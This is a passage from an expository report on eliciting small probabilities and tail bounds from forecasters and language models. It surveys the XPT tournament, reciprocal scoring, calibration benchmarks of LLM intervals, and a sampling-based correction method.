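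The XPT organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term risk estimates to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have settled the disagreement about the risks. Short-term skill might still carry over to long-term estimates, but nobody knows which of those estimates are right. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists 9%.

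Bailey's data include a more direct test of carry-over. He looked separately at the six national laboratories that had reported the most measurements of physical standards such as length and mass. Their errors on those standards had much lighter tails than most of his data, with ν near 10. When the same laboratories measured things like the mercury in salmon or the chromium in steel, ν was about 2.

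## Asking for the probability of a very rare event

Most of those records concern quantities, such as the mass of a particle or the revenue of a company. When a catastrophe has no such scale, the analyst has to ask how likely it is instead. People tend to set their upper bounds for quantities too low, but the probabilities they give for very rare events are often too high.

### Why errors near zero push answers up

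A probability can't go below zero, so someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 can err much further upward than downward. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* credits Baron and colleagues with naming this the end-of-scale effect in 2014. It also cites older experiments in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Suppose 100 experts all believe there is a 0.01% chance that an attack will cut power to a third of the country for a week next year. If five of them carelessly answer 1%, the average rises to about 0.06%, six times too high. If the same five carelessly answer zero, the average only falls to 0.0095%. The median stays at 0.01% in both cases, so there is good reason to report it. But the median will be wrong too if most of the experts answer 1% because smaller numbers feel unnatural.

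A model can therefore underestimate a danger when asked for a bound and overestimate the same danger when asked for a probability. In the cyber example, the true chance of $1,000 billion in damage was 2%, and the model's 1% bound of $40 billion was far too low. If the analyst asks the same model for the probability of at least $1,000 billion in damage, it might well return 5%, which is too high and contradicts its own bound.

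An analyst can't fix this by dividing every answer by ten, because some people go to the other extreme. Several forecasters in the XPT, the existential-risk tournament, put some extinction risks at exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves the zeros out of its averages. A geometric mean requires this, since a single zero would make it zero, but the omission makes the group look more worried than it was.

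### The public survey beside the tournament

The XPT researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, the respondents gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the medians for superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and experts (6% and 3%).

The researchers surveyed the same group again in a different format. They listed about ten events of known probability, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

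| Median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, discusses the result in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says these people may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

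The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. People asked a question twice may also conclude that their first answer was wrong. Separate groups would settle this. Some people would give percentages and others odds, and half of each group would see common examples while the other half saw rare ones.

The ratio between the two medians hardly changed. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for AI extinction in the first format and twice as large in the second. The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of which risk was larger, but almost no view of how large either one was. A policymaker could use such answers to rank risks, but not to calculate an expected loss.

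When Karger gave the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, who have thought more about the subject and probably would have changed their estimates less. But even a hundredfold drop in their estimates would change any cost-benefit analysis that uses them.

### Odds, scales and familiar events

Percentages are the most familiar format for probabilities but the least suitable for very small ones. On a slider that moves in whole percentage points, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is 100 times too high for someone who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000. People also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction but put the chance at about 15%.

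Coarse probability scales discard real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this by rounding the probabilities in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate. Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

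Odds such as "1 in 10,000" let people give small numbers without counting zeros after a decimal point. A logarithmic scale does this too. It spaces 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 equally, so a tenfold error looks the same size in either direction. But the analyst has to choose where the scale ends. A respondent with no idea might mark the middle, which is 1 in 1,000 on a scale running from certainty to 1 in a million, and 1 in 100,000 on one ending at 1 in 10 billion.

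Familiar events give people a point of comparison, which can raise or lower their estimates. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is 1 in 300,000, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger did not claim that examples help on average.

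Researchers can test formats on questions like this one, whose answers are known from statistics. Karger described early results from such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger wasn't sure the result would last. Until there is better evidence, an analyst can list events both more and less likely than any plausible answer, ask for the probability in two formats, and report both results so that the reader knows if they differ a thousandfold.

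### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Nobody can reward a forecast of extinction by 2100 once the outcome is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters immediately for predicting each other's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams, and asks each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize is larger when the squared difference between the prediction and that median is smaller. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

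An example with three forecasters illustrates the main danger. They win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The forecasters will all give the careful answer if they all know that at least one of them always does the work, and they all expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

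The method also assumes that the group isn't biased. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so the best report is

(α × own estimate + π × expected consensus) / (α + π).

The two estimates are equal in their model because everyone receives unbiased information. Suppose instead that a forecaster believes a disaster has a 0.1% chance, expects the others to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. The forecaster's best report is then 0.91%, and a larger prize would move it closer to 1%. Similarly, a forecaster who was the only one to know of a weakness in the power grid would earn more by ignoring it.

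Squared differences, like the Brier score, give forecasters little reason to be careful with probabilities near zero. An organiser could instead measure the error in powers of ten, so that an answer a hundred times too low would have an error of two.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten outcomes about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. The median error scores for people's middle estimates (lower is better) were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable, and both were better than the control group's.

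When the researchers scored all five quantiles that people gave, predicting the panel did slightly worse than predicting the outcome (−0.51 against −0.61). But this score is a poor measure of tail estimates because it adds up the squared distance between each quantile and the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number for all five. Also, none of the questions concerned a very rare event.

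The evidence that reciprocal scoring can substitute for outcomes therefore comes from short-term forecasts of ordinary quantities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend it for existential risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, arguing that even modest gains in knowledge could save a great many lives. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of the risks. This could mean that the lower estimates are better, or that people near the middle of a group find it easier to guess where the middle is.

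### How language models state small probabilities

Language models round their answers much as people do. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had 11 models guess people's ages at death and state the probability that each guess was close. This table shows how many of the stated probabilities were multiples of 5%:

| Model | Multiples of 5% |
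|---|---|
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.1% |
| o3 | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0% |

A model that picked whole percentages without favouring any would give a multiple of five about 20% of the time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no sign of rounding to multiples of five. A model that always rounds this way can only answer 0% or 5% when the true probability is 0.1%.

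The models also overestimated the smallest probabilities in the test. On average, they gave a 34.2% chance that their guess was within one year of the actual age, when the real chance was 9.6%. They underestimated the chance of being within 20 years, giving 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%.

On other tasks, models mostly state probabilities at the very ends of the scale. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), four language models answered questions about animals, and between 89% and 99% of their stated probabilities were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers also calculated probabilities from the models' internal scores for each possible next word. When these calculated probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%, they favored the wrong answer 10% to 21% of the time.

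Some models do better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested forecasts of 1,367 real events, and when OpenAI's o3 gave an event a probability below 10%, the event almost never happened. But that range includes both 9% and 1 in 10,000, so the result doesn't show whether o3 can distinguish between them.

AI models give similar estimates of existential risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models and found a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. At their maximum reasoning setting, models raised the upper end of their 90% intervals by 2.7 percentage points. A panel of such models would do very well at reciprocal scoring, but they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence that 10% is right.

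Small changes in a question can move an answer by more than the probability of a rare event. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) added a favourable or unfavourable sentence, such as one about whether a startup's founder had experience, to everyday scenarios. GPT-5.4's probability estimates for the two versions differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. When a scenario stated the base rate, all the models repeated it. An analyst who supplies a base rate will therefore get a steadier answer, but may learn nothing new from it.

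### Checking related answers against each other

An analyst can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other without waiting for a catastrophe to show whether its probability was right. The simplest check is to ask the model for the probability that an event happens and, separately, the probability that it doesn't, which should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama did this with 16 models, and the average sum was off by between 4.2 percentage points (Gemini Pro 3.1) and 16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). Most sums were above 100%, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below it.

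On its own, a sum above 100% shows only that the model's answers are inconsistent. Cho and Koshiyama call such sums optimistic, but the model could have reached the same sum by overestimating failure rather than success. Their scenarios also had plausible probabilities between 20% and 80%, and errors may be smaller near zero.

The probabilities a system gives to a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but *Beyond Calibration* (2026) shows that the size of the error depends on the system. When the statement's probability was below 10% or above 90%, the sum was off by an average of about 2 points for Jev, a specialised decision model, and 27 points for Qwen3.8-27B. A model would be off by 27 points if, for example, it gave a statement 5% and its negation 68%.

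A harder check compares a direct answer with one built from parts. If an attack may or may not exploit a hidden flaw, the probability of a blackout should equal

P(flaw) × P(blackout if flaw) + P(no flaw) × P(blackout if no flaw).

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on problems of this form. The direct and combined answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Grok 4.7 came next, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's, which persisted however Potash phrased the question.

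Inconsistency was also a useful warning sign. In every model, the direct answers were further from the truth when the gap was large, typically two to five times further. Potash deliberately left out probabilities below 10% and above 90%, so the test doesn't show whether inconsistency also signals larger errors for very rare events.

Some measures of inconsistency also understate contradictions between probabilities near zero. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecasts. If a model gives an event 0.1% and its negation 99%, it implies both 0.1% and 1% for the same event, and the guaranteed profit is 0.0047. If it gives 50% and 40%, it implies both 50% and 60%, and the profit is 0.0102. The tenfold contradiction scores less than half as high, so an analyst who cares about rare events should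 compare the ratios between implied probabilities instead.

Different time periods provide another check. Suppose the analyst asks a model for the probability of the blackout attack in the next year, and it returns 1%. In a new conversation, the analyst asks about the next ten years, and it returns 2%. Both times, the model explains that it has assumed the same known risk every year, independent of what happened before. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without an attack is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the ten-year probability should be

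1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If the 2% is right, the annual probability should be 1 − 0.98^(1/10), or about 0.2%. The model can keep either answer but not both:

| One year | Consistent ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 40% |

As the last row shows, if a model rounds a small annual risk up to 5%, its answer implies a 40% chance of disaster within a decade.

Without the model's explanation, 1% for one year and 2% for ten wouldn't strictly contradict each other, because the ten-year probability only has to be at least as high as the one-year probability. Uncertainty about the annual risk also brings the two probabilities closer together. The expert who thought the annual probability was 90% likely to be 1 in 1,000 and 10% likely to be 1 in 10 should give 1.1% for one year and 7.4% for ten, whereas applying the simple formula to 1.1% gives 10.4% for ten years.

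The analyst can find the assumption behind the model's two estimates by asking how likely an attack is in the following nine years if the first year passes without one. The two estimates are consistent only if the answer is about 1%, which would make those nine years together no more dangerous than the first year alone. If the answer is 8% instead, the ten-year estimate has to rise from 2% to 8.9%.

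## Benchmarks of the intervals language models give

Consistency checks can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong, so several groups have tested models' intervals on hundreds of questions with known answers. With few exceptions, the intervals contained the true answer less often than their stated confidence levels implied.

### Forecasts of numbers in the news

QuantSightBench is the test closest to the analyst's question. Qin and Andriushchenko generated 1,000 numerical questions from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question is about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. They tested only models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main version of the test, each model could run unlimited searches of a collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving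 a lower value, a median and an upper value. The prompt specified a 90% interval and included an instruction to make it wide if the search found nothing relevant.

The paper gives these figures for eight of the 11 models:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
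| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Even the best model's intervals missed the true value 21% of the time, about twice the stated 10%. DeepSeek's missed at almost four times the stated rate. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a model's coverage by two or three points, so another set of questions might well reorder the models from Grok 4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

Coverage on true forecasts may be lower still. Qin and Andriushchenko filtered out questions that a model could answer by recall, but two of the three examples in their paper look like exceptions. One asks how many deaths had been confirmed by October 2025 in an Air India crash that happened in June. The other asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, an amount they had settled in November 2024. A model that searched well could have found both numbers.

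The researchers also computed the interval score on the logarithms of the values, so that questions with answers in the millions wouldn't dominate the result. This makes the penalty for enormous misses much smaller relative to the penalty for modest ones. For the cyber model's 90% interval of $0.3 billion to $8 billion, the penalty if damage turns out to be $1,000 billion is about 226 times the penalty for $12 billion on the ordinary interval score, but only about nine times on the logarithmic version. An analyst who worries about the largest losses shouldn't choose a model by this score alone.

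GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 with almost the same coverage because it placed its intervals more efficiently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still missed the true value 32% of the time.

### Higher levels and larger numbers

Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three widened their intervals at higher confidence levels, but by too little, so the gap between stated and actual coverage grew as the level rose from 80% to 95%.

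Even a constant gap between stated and actual coverage is a problem for tail bounds, because it multiplies the miss rate more at higher confidence levels. If coverage always falls 15 points short, an 80% interval misses 35% of the time instead of 20%, which is less than twice the stated rate. A 95% interval misses 20% of the time instead of 5%, or four times the stated rate, and a 99% interval misses 16% of the time instead of 1%, or 16 times the stated rate. If the gap grows with the confidence level, the 99% interval misses even more often.

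Coverage also fell as the true value got larger. When it was between 1 and 10, most models' 90% intervals covered it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%. But the size of a number depends on its unit, and the climate pledge of $300 billion counts as 300 in this test because the question was in billions. The researchers didn't ask the same question in different units, so the models may have trouble with long numbers or with the kinds of quantity that produce them. An analyst could easily check this by asking for the cyber damage once in dollars and once in billions of dollars.

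The widths of the intervals did contain some information. All the models gave relatively wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off.

### Statistics that nobody has published

A test that uses known facts may only measure what a model has memorised. To avoid this, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) built *OPENESTIMATE* from new statistics, which they calculated from three existing datasets covering jobs (Glassdoor), company finance (PitchBook) and the health of Americans (the NHANES survey). For most questions, they picked up to three conditions at random and averaged some quantity over the rows that met them. One such statistic is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. They dropped groups that were too small or whose average was within 5% of the overall average, which left 178 statistics.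 Anyone with the data can verify these, but few are likely to appear in a model's training text.

The models had to give a whole distribution instead of the two ends of an interval. Each chose a bell curve, a lognormal curve (which is skewed to the right and suits prices) or a beta curve (which stays between 0 and 1 and suits proportions), and supplied its parameters. This format allows very large errors. For example, a lognormal curve takes the logarithm of the median as a parameter, and the prompt included a warning that entering 30 instead of the logarithm of 30 produces a median of about 10 trillion. The smallest of the six models misread units so badly that the researchers left it out of most comparisons.

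Renda and colleagues compared the models' answers with what a statistician with no prior knowledge would conclude from a few random rows of data, such as five patients from the right group. Most models' average errors were at least as large as the statistician's errors from five rows. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than the statistician.

| Dataset | Against five rows | Against 30 rows |
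|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Jobs | 37% | 9% |

o4-mini's estimates were still useful as a starting point. Its distribution, updated with the five rows, beat the five rows alone about 70% of the time in each dataset. But an estimate about as informative as five rows gives very little information about a tail.

The models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about jobs. If bell curves are calibrated, 80% of the true values lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. On company finance, the range had to be widened to three standard deviations to cover that many, even for the best models. Company finance is probably the most like cyber damage of the three subjects, because a few very large deals can dominate the total. The models also tended to overestimate. In every dataset, more than a quarter of the true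 values fell in the lowest quarter of the stated distributions.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, used a similar method with newer models and found much worse coverage. They asked 11 models for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%.

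The wording of the questions may explain some of this shortfall. A typical question asked for a percentage of Germans "and a 95% confidence interval". Survey researchers often use that phrase for sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way with 500 respondents. A model that used this meaning would give a narrow interval however uncertain its estimate of the percentage was. By contrast, Renda and colleagues told their models to express uncertainty about the true average.

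The direction of the errors also varied. On percentages from the NHANES survey, the models that Hobor and colleagues tested gave a median answer of 18%, when the true median was 40%. Renda and colleagues had found that models overestimated averages from the same survey. The two studies used different models and statistics, but an analyst can't assume that a model errs on the safe side because it did so on another set of questions.

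### Prompts, reasoning effort and search

The simplest way to improve a model's intervals is to state the confidence level in the prompt. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for intervals without specifying a level, GPT-5.4's covered 68.2% of the true values. When they asked for 90% intervals, coverage rose to 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. Models also give ranges unprompted. GPT-5.1, asked for Montreal's population in 2027, added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. An analyst shouldn't treat such a range as a 90% interval.

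Other changes to the wording seem to affect models much less than people, whose coverage rose sharply in some experiments when they assigned probabilities to bins. Renda and colleagues had GPT-4o and o4-mini give either a distribution's parameters or five quantiles from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They also varied the general instructions and the models' randomness or reasoning effort. None of these changes had a consequential effect. Both models are now old, though, and Renda and colleagues didn't ask for the 99th percentile.

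The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed. Qin and Andriushchenko varied it in a version of their test that supplied a short background text instead of a search tool:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | not available |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

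Claude Opus 4.5 gained seven points of coverage, while GPT-5.1 gained nothing. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened the intervals but didn't significantly improve coverage. Their comparison is less reliable, because some models answered fewer questions at low effort, and the ones they answered tended to be easier. The difference in results may also come from the questions, because a model can reason about a news forecast from trends and background, but more thought won't supply a health statistic it never learned.

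In QuantSightBench, search helped weaker models most. The largest gains in coverage were for open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Stronger models gained little or lost coverage. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the true value 76% to 78% of the time with only the background text and 74.6% of the time with search.

Hobor and colleagues ran a small trial with 25 questions per dataset and measured errors in the estimates, not coverage. Web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error halved, but with so few questions this could be chance.

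A high number of searches can be a warning sign that a model's interval is too narrow. In QuantSightBench, coverage was about 86% when models searched once and 65% when they searched five times. The models searched more on hard questions but didn't widen their intervals enough, so the extra searching probably didn't cause the misses.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested several models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight GLM 5.3. The test is more like data analysis than forecasting. A program generates a small artificial world governed by hidden equations, along with a story and a table of data. For example, a model might have to estimate how much irrigation increases soil erosion when the table contains only noisy measurements of some variables. The model writes and runs its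 own code, then reports an estimate with a 95% interval. The researchers know the true effect because their program set it.

Across 12 models, only 39% of 2,231 such intervals contained the true value. GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage, and GPT-6 Astra reached 46%. Coverage across all models was 79% with clean data and 29% with the noisiest measurements.

In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close but the interval was too narrow. Half of these intervals would have had to be at least 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. Leban and colleagues read the code behind the failures of the eight leading models and found that 95% of it used standard formulas or resampled the data to get an interval. These methods account for chance in which rows ended up in the table, but not for the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

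One case shows how large that second uncertainty can be. The true effect was 0.42, and different ways of adjusting for another variable gave answers from 0.11 to 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs. Anyone who ran it only once would have seen one estimate and its interval, with no hint of the other two estimates.

Repeating the question is therefore worthwhile, but the spread of the answers isn't a reliable interval by itself. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) reports that intervals built this way, from repeated estimates of pavement measurements in photographs, were also too narrow.

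Newer models did better than their predecessors on the same tasks. On the harder of the two CausalDS exams, GPT-6 Astra's score was about half of GPT-5.5's, and Claude Fable 5.1's was about half of Claude Opus 4.8's. The score combines errors in estimates with penalties for bad intervals, so lower is better. The shortfall has therefore shrunk, at least on this kind of task, but it remains large. The 46% isn't comparable to the 75% that GPT-5.4 achieved on news questions, because the confidence levels and the tasks both differ. A fair comparison would need fresh news questions, since newer models may have seen the answers to the old ones in training.

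Forecasts of scientific experiments show a similar shortfall. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro predict how a planned change would affect a machine-learning system's performance, in 144 cases across 24 tasks. Its 80% intervals contained the result 51% of the time. When the researchers added a structured explanation of why the change should matter, the intervals became 21% wider but contained the result only 49% of the time, so they evidently didn't widen enough in the cases that needed it.

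### Confidence in factual answers

Models often look better calibrated when they state how likely an answer is to be right than when they give an interval. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models gave their preferred answers an average probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

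ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, and guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. Yet the 90% intervals from these same two models missed 26% and 21% of the time in QuantSightBench.

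Not all later models do well even at this easier task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time when it said it was about 98% confident. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents it read were free of distractions. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a much smaller open model on 300 multi-step questions. Gemini was more accurate, but its calibration error was about twice as large.

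Good calibration scores don't imply good tail bounds, because most tests of confidence average over all the answers and barely register errors at the extremes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and is perfectly calibrated on 900 of them. On the other 100, its stated confidence is 99.9%, but only 98% are right. Its error rate on those 100 answers is 20 times what its stated confidence implies, but its average calibration error over all 1,000 is only about 0.2 percentage points.

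The task is also different, because a model that gives a tail bound has to find the value itself instead of judging one that someone else supplies. People find that harder, and models may also be too confident in values they have just produced. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's own replies, depending on how the researchers asked for a confidence rating.

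The analyst could easily try this by showing the model its $40 billion bound in a new conversation, as someone else's figure, and asking how likely the damage is to exceed it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, so it is unknown whether this works for bounds until someone tests it on questions with known answers.

### How far the results reach into the tail

Few of the benchmark questions resemble questions about catastrophes. Of the 1,000 in QuantSightBench, 113 concern culture and entertainment and 96 concern sport, compared with 70 for science, health and the environment together. The way the researchers made the questions also removes much of the difficulty of forecasting disasters. A question about the death toll of a plane crash reveals that the plane crashed, whereas an analyst estimating the damage from cyberattacks next year doesn't know whether a catastrophic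 one will happen, and most of the uncertainty about the damage comes from that.

These coverage figures, like those for people, combine misses at both ends. The true value exceeded Gemini 3.1 Pro's upper bounds about 10% of the time if its misses were evenly split, and 21% of the time if they were all at the top, compared with the intended 5%. Judging an upper bound therefore requires separate counts of the misses above and below the interval.

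The confidence levels are modest too. The highest is 95% in QuantSightBench, CausalDS and the study by Hobor and colleagues. FermiEval, a 2025 test, used 99% intervals, which contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Even the upper end of a 99% interval is just a 1-in-200 bound.

Results at 90% leave a wide range of possibilities further out. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 75.3% of the true values. Suppose that its misses were evenly split and that it spaces its more extreme quantiles as a bell curve would. Its actual errors could follow a wider bell curve, or they could follow the fat-tailed Student-t distribution with ν = 2 that roughly described the worst physics measurements. Both fit the 75.3% exactly, but they imply different failure rates for its upper bounds:

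| Upper bound | Stated exceedance rate | Actual rate, bell curve | Actual rate, fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.99 quantile | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.999 quantile | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

At the 0.999 quantile, the bound fails either 15 or 47 times as often as stated, and collecting more 90% intervals would not show which. Benchmark designers could partly settle this by also asking each model for its 0.99 quantile. A test with 1,000 questions is already large enough to check 1% bounds on ordinary quantities, provided that the questions are reasonably independent.

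## Correcting the intervals of language models

Most of those benchmarks stop at 95%, and asking a model for a higher confidence level may not produce a safer bound. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) requested intervals at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%, and coverage hardly rose with the level. An analyst who needs a 1% bound therefore has to correct the model's interval or elicit its uncertainty another way.

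### Higher levels, same coverage

Their benchmark, FermiEval, consists of 1,000 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a US competition for school students. The answers are powers of ten. For example, it would take about 10¹³ pennies to cover Pennsylvania. The models also gave both ends of each interval as whole powers of ten. Half the questions were for tuning and half for testing.

The main models were small, cheap ones that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of xAI's Grok. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Its intervals therefore missed the true value almost four times as often as they should have at 90%, and 36 times as often at 99%. Newer models do widen their intervals at higher levels, as Qin and Andriushchenko found, but not by enough.

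Rounding may explain part of the flat coverage, because a slightly wider interval often has the same endpoints after rounding to whole powers of ten. It doesn't explain why coverage was so low at every level.

### A random slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its knowledge each time it answers a question. Under this hypothesis, the model's full knowledge implies a distribution F, but each answer is based on a slice of F that holds a share β of the probability, which the model treats as the whole distribution. The slice starts at a random quantile I, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β.

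A 1 − α interval runs from the α/2 quantile of the slice to its 1 − α/2 quantile. In the full distribution, these are the quantiles I + βα/2 and I + β(1 − α/2). If F is calibrated, coverage is the difference between them:

β(1 − α/2) − βα/2 = β(1 − α).

Coverage can then never exceed β, whatever level the analyst requests. A β of 0.65 comes close to the best fit for GPT-4o-mini:

| Requested level | Predicted coverage, β = 0.65 | Measured coverage |
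|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The hypothesis predicts a rise of about six points between 90% and 99%, but the measured rise was one point. With 500 test questions, chance can easily move each measurement by two points or more, so the data don't rule the hypothesis out. A simpler explanation, that the model gives much the same interval whatever confidence level it is asked for, fits slightly better.

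The difference matters because the slice hypothesis implies a cheap remedy. Suppose the analyst asks the same question many times and collects the lower bounds. The proof that they contain the right answer takes two lines:

- Each lower bound lies at the quantile I + αβ/2 of F, which is spread evenly between αβ/2 and 1 − β + αβ/2.
- The α/2 quantile of that spread is αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

The α/2 quantile of the sampled lower bounds is therefore the true α/2 quantile of F, and the analyst doesn't need to know β. The same argument works for the upper bounds.

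For a 98% interval with β at 0.65, the sampled upper bounds would lie between the 0.6435 and 0.9935 quantiles of F. A single "1% bound" could have a 0.65% to 36% chance of being too low, with an average of 18%. The median of the sampled bounds, which most people would report, would also be too low 18% of the time. The 99th percentile of the sampled bounds is at the 0.6435 + 0.99 × 0.35 = 0.99 quantile of F, where a 1% bound should be.

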